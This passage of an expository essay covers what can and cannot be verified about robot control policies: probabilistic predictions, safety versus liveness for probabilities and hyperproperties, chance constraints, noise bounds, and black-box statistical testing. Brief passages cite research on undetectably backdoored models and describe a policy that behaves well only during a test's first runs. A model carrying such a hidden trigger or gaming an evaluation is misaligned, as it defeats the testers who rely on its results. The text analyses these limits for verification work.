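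Multiplying the five probabilities also assumes that the legs are independent. VIPARS started a fresh calculation at each waypoint, so it assigned a robot that had barely reached the second waypoint the same chance of reaching the third as one that had arrived perfectly. But errors in position and heading can carry over from one leg to the next.

The 2017 paper provides a tougher test because it compares predictions and results for many time limits. In one mission, where the robot used a map and a laser scanner to work out its position, VIPARS predicted an 18% chance of success with a limit of 415 seconds. The robot succeeded in 76% of 50 runs, far too large a difference to be due to chance. Most runs took about the same time, so the probability of success rose steeply as the limit increased, and a small error in the predicted duration was enough to cause a large error in the predicted probability.

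Lyons and colleagues advise designers to avoid limits in this uncertain range and choose ones for which VIPARS predicts almost certain success. Those predictions were more accurate. In a mission with two robots and up to three obstacles, the observed success rate over 100 trials was at least 99% wherever VIPARS predicted 100%. VIPARS therefore seems more useful for finding a comfortable margin than for distinguishing a 72% chance of success from a 60% chance. A prediction of 100% is still not literally a guarantee, since a single failure is enough to refute it.

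### Which steps fail for a neural network?

Lyons, Arkin and colleagues write in *Getting it right the first time*, an undated position paper, that their translation is "strongly based on the structure of behavior-based programs" in MissionLab and would be harder for software with an arbitrary structure. A behaviour-based program responds to a fixed set of sensor events until a trigger switches it to another behaviour. This gives VIPARS short loops to merge and simple expressions to substitute.

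The first two steps could still work for a trained neural network. A network that repeatedly reads a sensor and issues a command is already a loop, and SysGen needs only information about when the network sends and receives messages. FloGen, however, needs an expression for what the network does with its input. If the weights are available, they provide that expression, though it may have millions of terms. If the network is in a sealed computer, there is no expression to substitute.

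Even with the weights, moving the distribution through the network would be difficult. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit acts as an "if" that can split a bell curve in two. Twenty units could produce up to $2^{20}$ pieces, more than a million, and VIPARS kept 10. VIPARS was not designed to prove properties of networks from their weights, though other methods are.

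A policy that uses camera images also needs a different sensor model. In the search mission, the camera model calculated its output from the positions of the robot and the bucket, so it did not have to model images. For a network that takes pixels as input, the model would have to give a probability distribution over the images the camera might produce.

Lyons and colleagues came closest to including a black box in 2017, when they connected VIPARS to an existing program for Monte Carlo localisation. Their general method draws sample positions from the distribution, runs the program on each and builds a new distribution from the outputs. In the experiment, they simplified this by running the program only on the average position and adding a fixed amount of spread. A black-box neural network could replace the program if a model supplied its inputs, but the result would then be an estimate from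 the inputs tried, not a calculation that covers every case.

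## Are the two kinds of statement really different?

The proof about the corridor robot covered every run, so a single run could refute it, whereas VIPARS predicted percentages, which no single run can refute. But if we treat both as requirements on the whole closed loop, the distinction between safety and liveness applies to probabilities too. How a requirement is classified can then depend on whether its limit is "at most 0.5" or "less than 0.5".

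### Requirements that no single run can break

Suppose a robot must reach B in at least 90% of runs, and in one run it ends up in a ditch. That run doesn't violate the requirement, because up to 10% of runs may fail.

No set of traces can express this requirement. A system satisfies a trace property if all its traces belong to the set, so removing some of the traces cannot make it violate the property. But suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of runs and passes through a certain door in all of the successful runs and none of the others. Locking that door leaves only runs that were already possible, yet the success rate drops to zero.

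The two kinds of statement remain different even when each run gets a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (2023) extends the classification to properties that assign each trace a value, such as a cost. One such value is the smallest gap the robot leaves between itself and a box, which never increases as the run is watched for longer. That value depends on one run, whereas a mean or a success rate depends on all of them.

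Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, discuss the same problem in contracts for computer services. A contract might limit the mean response time to one second. If the limit applies to the mean within each run, it is a trace property. If it applies to the mean over all runs, it is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to cover such requirements. A trace property $P$ is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of sets of traces, one for each acceptable system. For a system with the set of traces $T$,

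$$T \text{ satisfies } P \iff T \subseteq P, \qquad T \text{ satisfies } \mathbf{H} \iff T \in \mathbf{H}.$$

Many hyperproperties do not involve averages. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) gives the example of robustness, the requirement that disturbances should not push a system far from its expected trajectory. For a robot, this could mean that any two runs that start within 1 cm of each other stay within 10 cm of each other, a requirement that only a pair of runs can violate.

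Clarkson and Schneider defined safety and liveness for hyperproperties by letting the observer see more than one run. In the 1985 definitions, the observer watches the beginning of a single run. In theirs, the observer can also restart the system, and so collects a finite set of finite runs. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty, or "hypersafety", if every violation can be detected from some such set, and neither extending the runs nor adding more could undo it. It is a liveness hyperproperty, or "hyperliveness", if every such set could still come from an acceptable system. As with trace properties, every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

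The two-run robustness requirement is a hypersafety property. Clarkson and Schneider show that if some fixed number $k$ of runs is always enough to expose a violation, we can check the requirement by proving an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. We can therefore prove robustness with an invariant that describes the distance between two copies of the robot.

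A limit on the mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness. However slow the runs have been so far, one more run with many quick responses could bring the mean down. Clarkson and Schneider put a high probability of finishing a task within a given time in the same class. For an observer who only collects runs, then, "reaches B within 100 seconds in at least 90% of runs" is a liveness requirement despite its deadline. Even after a thousand failures in a row, the next million runs could all succeed. (That would be extremely unlikely, which is why statistics can still help.)

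However, a set of traces leaves out how often each trace occurs. Two robots can have the same possible traces even if one succeeds in 99% of runs and the other in 1%. Clarkson and Schneider solve this by recording the probability of each transition in the states, so that a finite observation can include probabilities. This affects how requirements are classified. For example, they find that a security requirement comparing the probabilities of different outputs is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states, but not if it has infinitely many.

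### Trees instead of traces

In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) included probabilities from the start. They consider Markov chains, which are systems that move between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. All the runs of such a system form a tree that starts at the initial state and branches at each step into the possible next states, with a probability on each branch.

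A requirement is now a set of trees, and a finite observation is the top of a tree, cut off after some number of steps. A requirement is a safety property if every tree that violates it has a finite top that cannot be continued into a tree that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite top can be continued into a tree that satisfies it. These are the 1985 definitions with trees in place of traces, and every requirement is again the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

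One of their examples is "the probability of reaching $b$ through $a$-states is at most 0.5". Let $a$ mean that the robot is still driving and $b$ that it has hit a box. Suppose the robot hits a box with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise keeps driving. The probability that it has hit one is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.469$ after six steps and $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.522$ after seven. The first seven steps of the tree therefore break the requirement, and no later step can lower this probability. The same reasoning applies to any tree. Every collision happens after finitely many steps, so the probability of a collision by step $k$ approaches the total probability of a collision as $k$ grows. If that total is above 0.5, the probability passes 0.5 at some finite step, so the requirement is a safety property.

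If we replace "at most 0.5" with "less than 0.5", it no longer is. Katoen and colleagues use a chain that, at each step, stays in $a$ with probability 0.2, moves to $b$ with probability 0.4 and moves to a third state, $c$, with probability 0.4. Let $c$ mean that the robot has parked for good. The probability of a collision within $k$ steps is

$$0.5\,(1 - 0.2^k) = 0.4,\ 0.48,\ 0.496,\ \ldots$$

The total is exactly 0.5, which breaks the requirement. But after any finite number of steps it is still below 0.5, and it would stay below 0.5 if the robot parked next. So every finite top of this tree can be continued in a way that meets the requirement. The requirement is not a liveness property either, because if the robot hits a box with probability 0.6 at the first step, no continuation can meet it. (The paper's example for this second point, a tree that starts in $c$, doesn't work because a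 parked robot satisfies the requirement.) No measurement could distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one slightly below it, so writing "at most" instead makes no practical difference to a designer.

"The probability of eventually reaching $b$ is at least 0.5", where $b$ now means arrival at B, is a liveness property because, whatever the first thousand steps of the tree look like, every branch could still continue with the robot arriving. As in the 1985 definition, this continuation doesn't have to be physically possible.

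"Reach B, avoiding obstacles until then, with probability at least 0.5" is neither a safety nor a liveness property, and the same is true of the version without a probability. Its safety half is "with probability at least 0.5, the robot has no collision before arriving at B", which a robot that circles forever without a collision also satisfies. In the version without a probability, "eventually reach B" can serve as the liveness half, but here "eventually reach B with probability at least 0.5" is not enough, because different runs can satisfy the two halves. Suppose a robot circles forever without a collision in half of its runs and, in the other half, hits a box and then drives on to B. It has no collision before arrival with probability 0.5, and it arrives with probability 0.5, but it never arrives without a collision. For the same reason, a robot that avoids collisions in 90% of runs and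 arrives in 90% of runs may do both in only 80%.

Katoen and colleagues also express the classification in terms of counterexamples. A requirement is a safety property exactly when every violation has a finite counterexample, and a liveness property exactly when no violation has one. For the robot that hits a box with probability 0.1 at each step, the counterexample to "at most 0.5" is a list of seven short runs, the first ending in a crash at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. No single run is a violation, but together their probabilities (0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on) add up to 0.522, which is above the 0.5 limit.

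The list works as a counterexample only because it includes the probabilities, which come from a model. This explains why the two papers' definitions can put the same requirement in different classes. If we know the whole tree for the first 100 seconds, we know exactly how likely the robot is to reach B in that time, so "within 100 seconds in at least 90% of runs" is a safety property in Katoen and colleagues' sense. Someone who can only observe the robot's runs doesn't see their probabilities, so for that person the same requirement is hyperliveness.

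### What a deadline adds

Adding a deadline to "eventually reach B" makes it a safety property. Completing *n* traversals from A to B by time *t* is also a safety property, although Lyons and colleagues list it under liveness.

This classification relies on the clock reaching *t*. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) also classes "a result within two seconds" as a safety property, but treats the ticking of the clock as a liveness requirement. Without that requirement, the states of a trace could carry the times 50, 75, 87.5 seconds and so on, each halving the time left before a 100-second deadline. The clock would never reach 100 seconds, so the robot could fail to reach B without missing the deadline. Henzinger dealt with this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. A loop that runs at a fixed rate meets this condition, because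 counting its steps measures the time.

A deadline also removes the difference between upper and lower limits on probability. Without one, "hits a box with probability at most 0.5" is a safety property and "reaches B with probability at least 0.5" is a liveness property. If both must be settled within 100 seconds, the first 1,000 steps of the tree give the exact probabilities, so both become safety properties, as does a property with the strict limit "less than 0.5".

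But a deadline can also turn a certainty into a probability below 1. Suppose a robot tries to get through a revolving door once a minute and succeeds half the time. It gets through eventually with probability 1, but within ten minutes with probability $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or about 99.9%. A longer deadline raises this probability but never to exactly 1.

### Certain, almost certain and probable

A property can hold with probability 1 and still fail in some run. The robot at the revolving door has one possible run in which every attempt fails, forever. That run has probability zero, but it is still a trace of the system, so "the robot gets through in every run" is false even though "the robot gets through with probability 1" is true.

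Katoen and colleagues note that the two kinds of statement are equivalent for a property such as "the robot never hits a box". If a run of a Markov chain contains a collision, the collision comes after finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the run up to the collision also has a probability above zero. So if a collision is possible, the probability of avoiding one is less than 1.

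This reasoning works only if we can list the states one by one, as in a Markov chain. Positions and sensor errors vary continuously, and any exact value of a continuous error usually has probability zero. If the robot hits a box only when the error is exactly 10 cm, a collision is possible but has probability zero. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a permanently safe system to stay in its safe region "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

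Safety claims therefore come in three strengths. Safety is certain if no possible run breaks the rule, almost certain if the runs that break it have a total probability of zero, and probable if a whole run obeys the rule with at least a stated probability, such as 99%. An engineer can usually ignore the difference between certain and almost certain safety. Probable safety is much weaker, and it means little unless we know how long a run lasts.

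### Safe at each moment or safe throughout

A designer can attach the probability to each moment or to the whole run. The example criterion for VIPARS, that two robots keep their distance with probability at least 80% at every moment, does the former. Suppose a run has ten steps, each safe with probability 0.8 independently of the others. The probability that the whole run is safe is then

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107.$$

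To be safe throughout with probability 0.8, the robot would need a probability of about 0.978 at each step.

Real steps are rarely independent, and we can't tell from the 80% figure for each moment how they are related. If the same fifth of runs is unsafe at every moment, 80% of runs are safe throughout. If different runs fail at different moments, there may be no run that is safe throughout. The reverse inference does hold. If 80% of runs are safe throughout, at least 80% are safe at each moment.

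Control engineers call a limit of this kind a chance constraint. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that some existing planning methods apply the constraint to each time point separately, so they don't guarantee the stated level of safety for the whole trajectory.

The traditional way to turn limits on the risk at each moment into a limit for a whole run is to use Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the risk of a ten-step run to at most 20%, a designer can allow each step a risk of 2%. This is only slightly stricter than the 2.2% that would be enough if the steps were independent, and it works however the steps are related.

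It works less well when the steps are short. If a manoeuvre lasts ten seconds and the designer checks the distance ten times a second, each check may have a risk of 0.2%. At a thousand checks a second, the allowance falls to 0.002%. The robot's real risk hardly changes, since a robot that is too close now will almost certainly still be too close a millisecond later, but Boole's inequality counts each of those moments as a separate failure. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) warns that with finer and finer time steps, the planner may find no acceptable route at all. Its remedy is to take the worst moment of each run first and then measure the risk. If $G_t$ is the amount by which the robot breaks the rule at time $t$ (negative if it obeys), the planner limits

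$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(\max_t G_t\bigr) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \max_t\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_t).$$

Even a constraint on a whole plan may not cover the whole run. In model predictive control, a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan might have a 95% chance of being safe from start to finish, but the robot's actual run is made up of the first steps of many different plans. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that this makes the real probability of a violation difficult to assess.

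### Noise with and without limits

The longer a run lasts, the less likely it is to stay safe throughout. Suppose a robot takes ten steps per second, and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure.

| Time | Steps | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 96.5% |
| 27.8 hours | 1,000,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 week | 6,048,000 | 0.24% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

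Some kinds of noise make a constant risk like this unavoidable. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example. At each step, a controller can choose any position on a line, but noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 then shifts the system. The system is safe while it stays less than 1 unit from the centre. Aiming for the centre every time is the best strategy, but the system still has about a 32% chance of failing at each step, so its chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%.

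A normal distribution is unbounded, so an error of any size can occur, though large ones are very rare. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states the general result that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will eventually leave any bounded region with probability 1. Better control can only delay this.

The result assumes that the noise never stops. If the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the probability of surviving forever is exactly 1/2. The risk may fall this fast for a robot that parks in a garage and switches itself off, but not for one that has to keep shuttling between A and B.

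If the noise has a hard limit, every run can stay safe forever. The corridor robot's sensor, for example, was never wrong by more than 10 cm, and the robot's gap to the next box never fell below 4 cm. Now suppose the sensor error instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so about 95% of readings are still within 10 cm of the truth. A robot standing 4 cm from a box should stay put, but it advances if the sensor reads 20 cm or more, which requires an error of at least 16 cm. This happens in about 7 readings out of 10,000. At ten independent readings per second, the robot drives into the box after about two and a half minutes on average.

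Fochesato and colleagues treat bounded and unbounded noise separately. For a class of simple systems with bounded noise, they look for a controller that stays safe forever, even if the noise is always as harmful as possible. For unbounded noise, they look for one that stays safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a chosen probability.

Even when noise is bounded, safety is not always certain, and knowing the noise's distribution can then help a lot. Suppose a robot starts 5 m from danger, and its controller keeps this margin from shrinking on average. Noise can reduce the margin by at most 1 m per step and has a standard deviation of 10 cm. A worst-case analysis would subtract 1 m at every step, so it could guarantee safety for only five steps.

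Cosner and colleagues compare two inequalities that give better answers. Ville's inequality applies to a quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average. The probability that the quantity ever exceeds a value $a$ is at most its starting value divided by $a$. Suppose the margin can never be more than 10 m. The used-up part starts at 5 m and has to exceed 10 m before the robot is in danger, so the probability of danger is at most 50%. This argument is like the invariant proof for the corridor robot, but its condition applies to the average step instead of every step.

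Freedman's inequality also uses the size of the noise. For $K$ steps, a starting margin $h$, a largest loss per step $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, it gives

$$P(\text{danger within } K \text{ steps}) \le \left(\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda + \xi^2}\right)^{\lambda + \xi^2} e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h}{\delta}, \quad \xi^2 = \frac{K\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For 100 steps, $\lambda = 5$ and $\xi^2 = 1$, so the probability is at most 0.3%. A designer who required certainty would reject this robot after five steps.

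A hard limit on noise is also an assumption, and measurement can't show that a sensor will never be wrong by more than 10 cm. But a proof that relies on the limit is still useful if the noise sometimes exceeds it. Suppose the corridor robot's noise exceeds its limits with probability at most one in a million at each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that this happens at least once in an hour (36,000 steps) is at most $36{,}000 \times 0.000001$, or 3.6%. The proof covers every run in which the noise stays within its limits, so the robot keeps its 4 cm gap for the whole hour with probability at least 96.4%. Over 28 hours, the upper bound on the probability of exceeding the limits passes 1, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

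## What can be established from behaviour alone?

The calculation that the corridor robot would stay safe for an hour with probability at least 96.4% relied on a proof that used a line of the policy's code. If the policy is in a sealed computer, an evaluator cannot read that code and can only run the robot, record the trace and restart it. Such records support some conclusions without any knowledge of the policy, but others, including the claim that the robot never hits anything, require an added assumption.

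### One bad run, or a thousand good ones

A single collision refutes the claim that a policy never touches a box, but no finite number of collision-free runs can confirm it. We can prove that such runs are not enough by constructing a second policy.

Call the policy in the computer $\pi$, and suppose it is a fixed rule that turns each sensor reading into a command. After any finite number of runs, it has responded to a finite set of readings. Pick a reading $x$ that is not in this set but that the sensor could produce, and define

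$$\pi'(y) = \begin{cases} \text{advance 5 cm} & \text{if } y = x,\\ \pi(y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the same noise, $\pi'$ would have given the same commands as $\pi$ in every recorded run, so the evaluator would have the same records whichever policy was running. Any method that classifies $\pi$ as safe from these records must therefore classify $\pi'$ as safe too, even though $\pi'$ may be unsafe. For example, let $\pi$ be the corridor policy and $x$ be 13.37 cm. If the robot stands 4 cm from a box and the sensor overestimates the gap by 9.37 cm, $\pi$ keeps the robot still, while $\pi'$ moves it forward at least 4 cm and into the box.

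The argument applies only if some possible readings have not been tested. A 12-bit range sensor has only 4,096 possible readings, so an evaluator could try them all. But a policy that uses the last ten readings can receive about $10^{36}$ combinations, and an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible versions, which are too many to test. A policy with a memory could also count its steps and behave well for only the first million, so a shorter test would not reveal the failure.

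Nobody would train $\pi'$ on purpose, and an engineer may reasonably believe that a real network has no such fault. But that belief is an assumption about the network that the runs did not establish. Hidden faults can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained model can carry a hidden behaviour that no feasible testing reveals.

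Even access to the code would not always help. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who may read a program and run it for as long as necessary before approving it. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Pérez-Acle proved that a procedure can catch every unsafe program by running each one until it does something forbidden, but that no procedure can confirm every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can reliably identify all the programs that comply, or all those that don't. These are worst-case results, so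 they do not rule out a proof for a particular program, such as the corridor policy.

A liveness property is harder still to test, because without further knowledge of the system, no finite run can even refute it. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) gives a partial solution for systems with finitely many states, even when the number of states is unknown.

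Suppose a robot should make only finitely many emergency stops, but some of its runs may contain infinitely many. An evaluator can search for such a bad run by running the robot in blocks of steps. At the end of each block, the evaluator looks at the second half of the run so far and restarts the robot if that half contains no emergency stop. The blocks get two steps longer with every restart, and are eight steps long after the fourth. If bad runs have nonzero probability, then with probability 1 the restarts eventually cease and the run that continues is a bad one. The evaluator can never be sure that the latest restart was the last, so Esparza and Grande suggest stopping after a long stretch without a restart and treating that run as a candidate violation.

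### Counting runs

A property is much easier to check from behaviour when it has a deadline, because each run then either satisfies or violates it and the evaluator can count the results. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) surveys methods that do this, which need only a system that someone can run.

Each run of a policy either meets a requirement such as "reaches B within 100 seconds without a collision" or fails it, with some unknown probability $p$ of success. The distribution of the number of successes in $n$ independent runs depends only on $n$ and $p$, so the evaluator can bound $p$ without knowing anything about the policy, the plant or the noise. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people the pollster asks and not on the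 size of the population.

A typical test decides whether $p$ is at least some threshold, such as 0.9. It can accept a bad robot or reject a good one by mistake, and the evaluator sets a limit on the probability of each error. If $p$ is very close to 0.9, no practical number of runs is enough to determine which side it is on. The evaluator therefore also chooses an "indifference region", such as 0.88 to 0.92, in which either answer is acceptable. These choices determine how many runs the test needs.

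For safety, the conclusion usually takes the form given in *SMC-ES* (2026), which applies the method to control policies. If the test ends without finding a violation, then with confidence at least $1 - \delta$, the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than "never", so $\pi'$ can satisfy it. If the reading 13.37 cm occurs in only one run in a million, $\pi'$ causes a collision in at most one run in a million, which is within a limit of one in a thousand.

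The evaluator must know that the test runs are independent and start under the same conditions. Each restart must therefore erase any memory of earlier runs from the sealed computer. Otherwise, the policy could behave well for a thousand runs and badly from then on.

Everything that varies between runs also needs a probability. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method fails for systems that mix random events with choices that have no probabilities attached. One example is a person who may step in front of the robot at any moment. Testers can step in front of it too, but the resulting percentage describes only how the robot behaves around those testers.

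A fixed policy makes its choices in a fixed way, so they do not cause this problem. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes "deep statistical model checking", which lets a trained network choose every action in a simulated task, such as a simple driving game, and counts the outcomes. The method can treat the network as a black box, but it needs an executable formal model of the task.

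A success rate also covers only the starting points the evaluator draws from. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for a whole region of safe states. They argue that, for a noisy black box, such a guarantee is generally infeasible over many steps without further knowledge, so they certify only one step. For example, they can certify with confidence at least $1-\delta$ that, from at least 99% of the safe states, a robot has at least a chosen probability of still being safe one step later.

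Wu and colleagues propose applying this again at every step. But the 99% is a share of the region, not of the robot's time. If the only doorway between A and B is in the other 1%, the robot enters that 1% on every trip between them.

### The transition nobody saw

Without a deadline, counting runs is not enough. Legay and Delahaye reported in 2010 that no technique could verify such claims for a black box. Daca and colleagues explain the difficulty with a small Markov chain, which we can picture as a robot in a building. The robot starts at $s$. In half of its runs it goes to the goal, $r$, and in the other half it enters a room where it moves between two spots, $t$ and $u$. The evaluator watches one of these runs and records

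$$s\;t\;u\;t\;t\;u\;t\;u\;u\;t.$$

If the robot can never leave the room, its probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. But there might be a transition from $u$ to $r$ that simply has not happened yet. Let its probability be $q$. The robot keeps returning to $u$, so if $q$ is above zero, it will eventually make this transition with probability 1. Therefore

$$P(\text{eventually reach } r) = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } q = 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } q > 0.\end{cases}$$

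Longer tests do not solve the problem, because $q$ can be as small as we like. If $q$ is one in a billion, an evaluator who watches a million visits to $u$ has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the transition. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the same transition would hardly matter, since it would change the probability of success by less than one in a million.

Finite runs still support some conclusions when there is no deadline. A lower bound on the probability that a robot reaches $r$ within 1,000 steps is also a lower bound on the probability that it ever reaches $r$. Finite runs can likewise give a lower bound on the probability that the robot ever collides, but they cannot give a useful upper bound on either probability. This is a greater problem for collisions, because showing that a robot is safe requires an upper bound.

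Daca and colleagues repair the inference by adding one fact, a minimum transition probability. Suppose the evaluator knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the room had an exit, it would start from $t$ or $u$, and the robot would have at least a 1% chance of taking it on each visit to that spot. In the record above, the robot moved on from each spot four times without leaving the room. This is weak evidence that the room is closed, because a room with an exit could produce such a record with probability up to $0.99^4$, or about 96%. After about 500 such visits to each spot, the bound falls to $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The evaluator can then declare the room closed with more than 99% confidence, stop the run and count it as a failure.

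The general proof is just as short. Let $K$ be a set of states that the robot seems unable to leave. If $K$ does have an exit, at least one of its states has a transition out with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The set can look closed after $k$ visits to each state only if the robot has missed that exit $k$ times, so

$$P(K \text{ looks closed after } k \text{ visits to each state}) \le (1 - p_{\min})^k.$$

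This limits how often the evaluator will mistake an open room for a closed one. It is not the probability that a particular room is closed, although Daca and colleagues word their example that way.

A run may pass through several rooms that look closed before it reaches one that is closed, and the evaluator could be wrong about each of them. The algorithm therefore requires more visits for each new room, which keeps the chances of error below $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on, and so keeps the total below $\delta$. With $p_{\min}$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, the first room needs 528 visits to each spot, and each later room needs about 69 more than the one before.

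In simulations, the algorithm took 31 seconds on a model with about 1.7 quadrillion states. But it ran out of time on a model with 39 states, whose runs can pass through many false candidates.

A minimum transition probability is easy to find if the system is itself a computer model, as these were. It is much harder to justify for a physical robot, whose position varies continuously and which may never be in exactly the same state twice, let alone 500 times. Testing cannot supply the number either, because there may be a rarer transition that nobody has seen. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers one alternative, a list of all possible transitions. Without either the minimum probability or the list, guarantees of this kind remain impossible in general.

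### Learning a policy is a different problem

Unseen transitions also limit what a learning algorithm can guarantee. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied goals written in linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". The algorithm tries out actions in an unknown environment, then produces a policy. They call a goal learnable if some algorithm can, in every environment and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, produce a policy whose chance of success is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples must depend only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

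They proved that a goal is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any trace determine whether it meets the goal. "Reach B within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach B" and "never hit a box" are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments like the following. A robot stands in front of two buttons, which usually do nothing. In one building, each press of the left button has a probability $p$ of opening the way to B, and each press of the right button has the same probability of locking the robot in forever. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. The best policy always presses the correct button and reaches B with probability 1. Until something happens, though, the algorithm cannot tell which building it is in and can only guess. To succeed in both buildings with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it needs at least

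$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,600 if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The algorithm does not know $p$, so no number fixed in advance is enough.

This theorem is about finding a nearly optimal policy, not judging a fixed one. If a sealed policy has reached B within a day in 990 of 1,000 independent runs, the evaluator can be confident that it usually reaches B, with or without a deadline, and does not need to know whether another policy would do better. Conversely, a particular network may fail at a learnable goal, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists and the manufacturer may not have used it.

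One way to avoid the theorem's limits is to change the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a goal is learnable if it gives each trace a score that late steps can hardly change. For example, a robot that arrives at step $T$ could score $0.99^T$, so arriving after step 1,000 would be worth almost nothing.

But a different goal can favour a different robot. A robot that always arrives at step 300 scores about 0.05, while one that arrives at step 10 in a tenth of its runs and never in the rest averages about 0.09. The other solution is to know more about the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists the minimum transition probability among the facts that existing guarantees rely on, along with measures of how long the system takes to settle or reach its goal.

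### What added assumptions permit

A useful assumption rules out the alternatives that fit the records equally well, such as $\pi'$ or the hidden exit. One such assumption is a limit on the number of states the policy can have. A limit of 1,000 excludes a policy that behaves well for exactly a million steps, because counting those steps takes about a million states.

Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, is designed for deterministic systems with finitely many states, a finite set of inputs and a reset. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program sends sequences of inputs to the system and builds a state diagram that fits the outputs. A model checker then searches the diagram for a path that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the program tries the same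 inputs on the real system. Either the system also breaks the requirement and the violation is real, or the diagram was wrong and the program corrects it. If the diagram contains no such path, the program runs more tests to look for differences between the diagram and the system.

If the system has at most $n$ states, enough tests can establish whether it satisfies a property. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) explains that tests can even refute a liveness property, such as the requirement that the system eventually reach a goal. Suppose the evaluator repeats a sequence of inputs $n + 1$ times and the system never reaches its goal. Because it has only $n$ states, it must have been in the same state at the end of two of those repetitions. It can therefore repeat the steps between them forever without reaching the goal.

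In the worst case, each extra state the system might have beyond those in the diagram multiplies the number of tests by the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs, ten extra states require ten billion times as many tests. Pellen and colleagues think it is typically unrealistic to assume a known limit on the number of states, and they use the method to find bugs instead. In a demanding set of industrial benchmarks, it found 94% of the safety violations, although it could not always learn the full model.

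Robots that move through continuous space require a different assumption. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that rely on smoothness, expressed as a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving the starting point by a distance $d$ changes the outcome by at most $Ld$. Suppose a robot without noise starts somewhere along a line, $L$ is 2, and the evaluator tests a starting point every 10 cm. In every test, the robot clears the nearest box by at least 15 cm. Every untested starting point is within 5 cm of a tested one, so the clearance from there is at least $15 - 2 \times 5 = 5$ cm. This bound holds for infinitely many starting points and involves no probability.

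The isolated fault in $\pi'$ would violate the smoothness assumption, but so does the original corridor policy, which switches abruptly from staying put to advancing when the reading reaches 20 cm. The evaluator must also know $L$ from a source other than the tests, because a fault between two grid points would make the true $L$ larger than the test results would indicate. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has a trillion points.

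| Added assumption | What finite testing can then establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | That a safety property is false, from one bad run | Good runs never confirm the property |
| Independent resets to the same conditions | Bounds on the probability of anything that a fixed horizon decides | No upper limit on the risk of a collision after the horizon |
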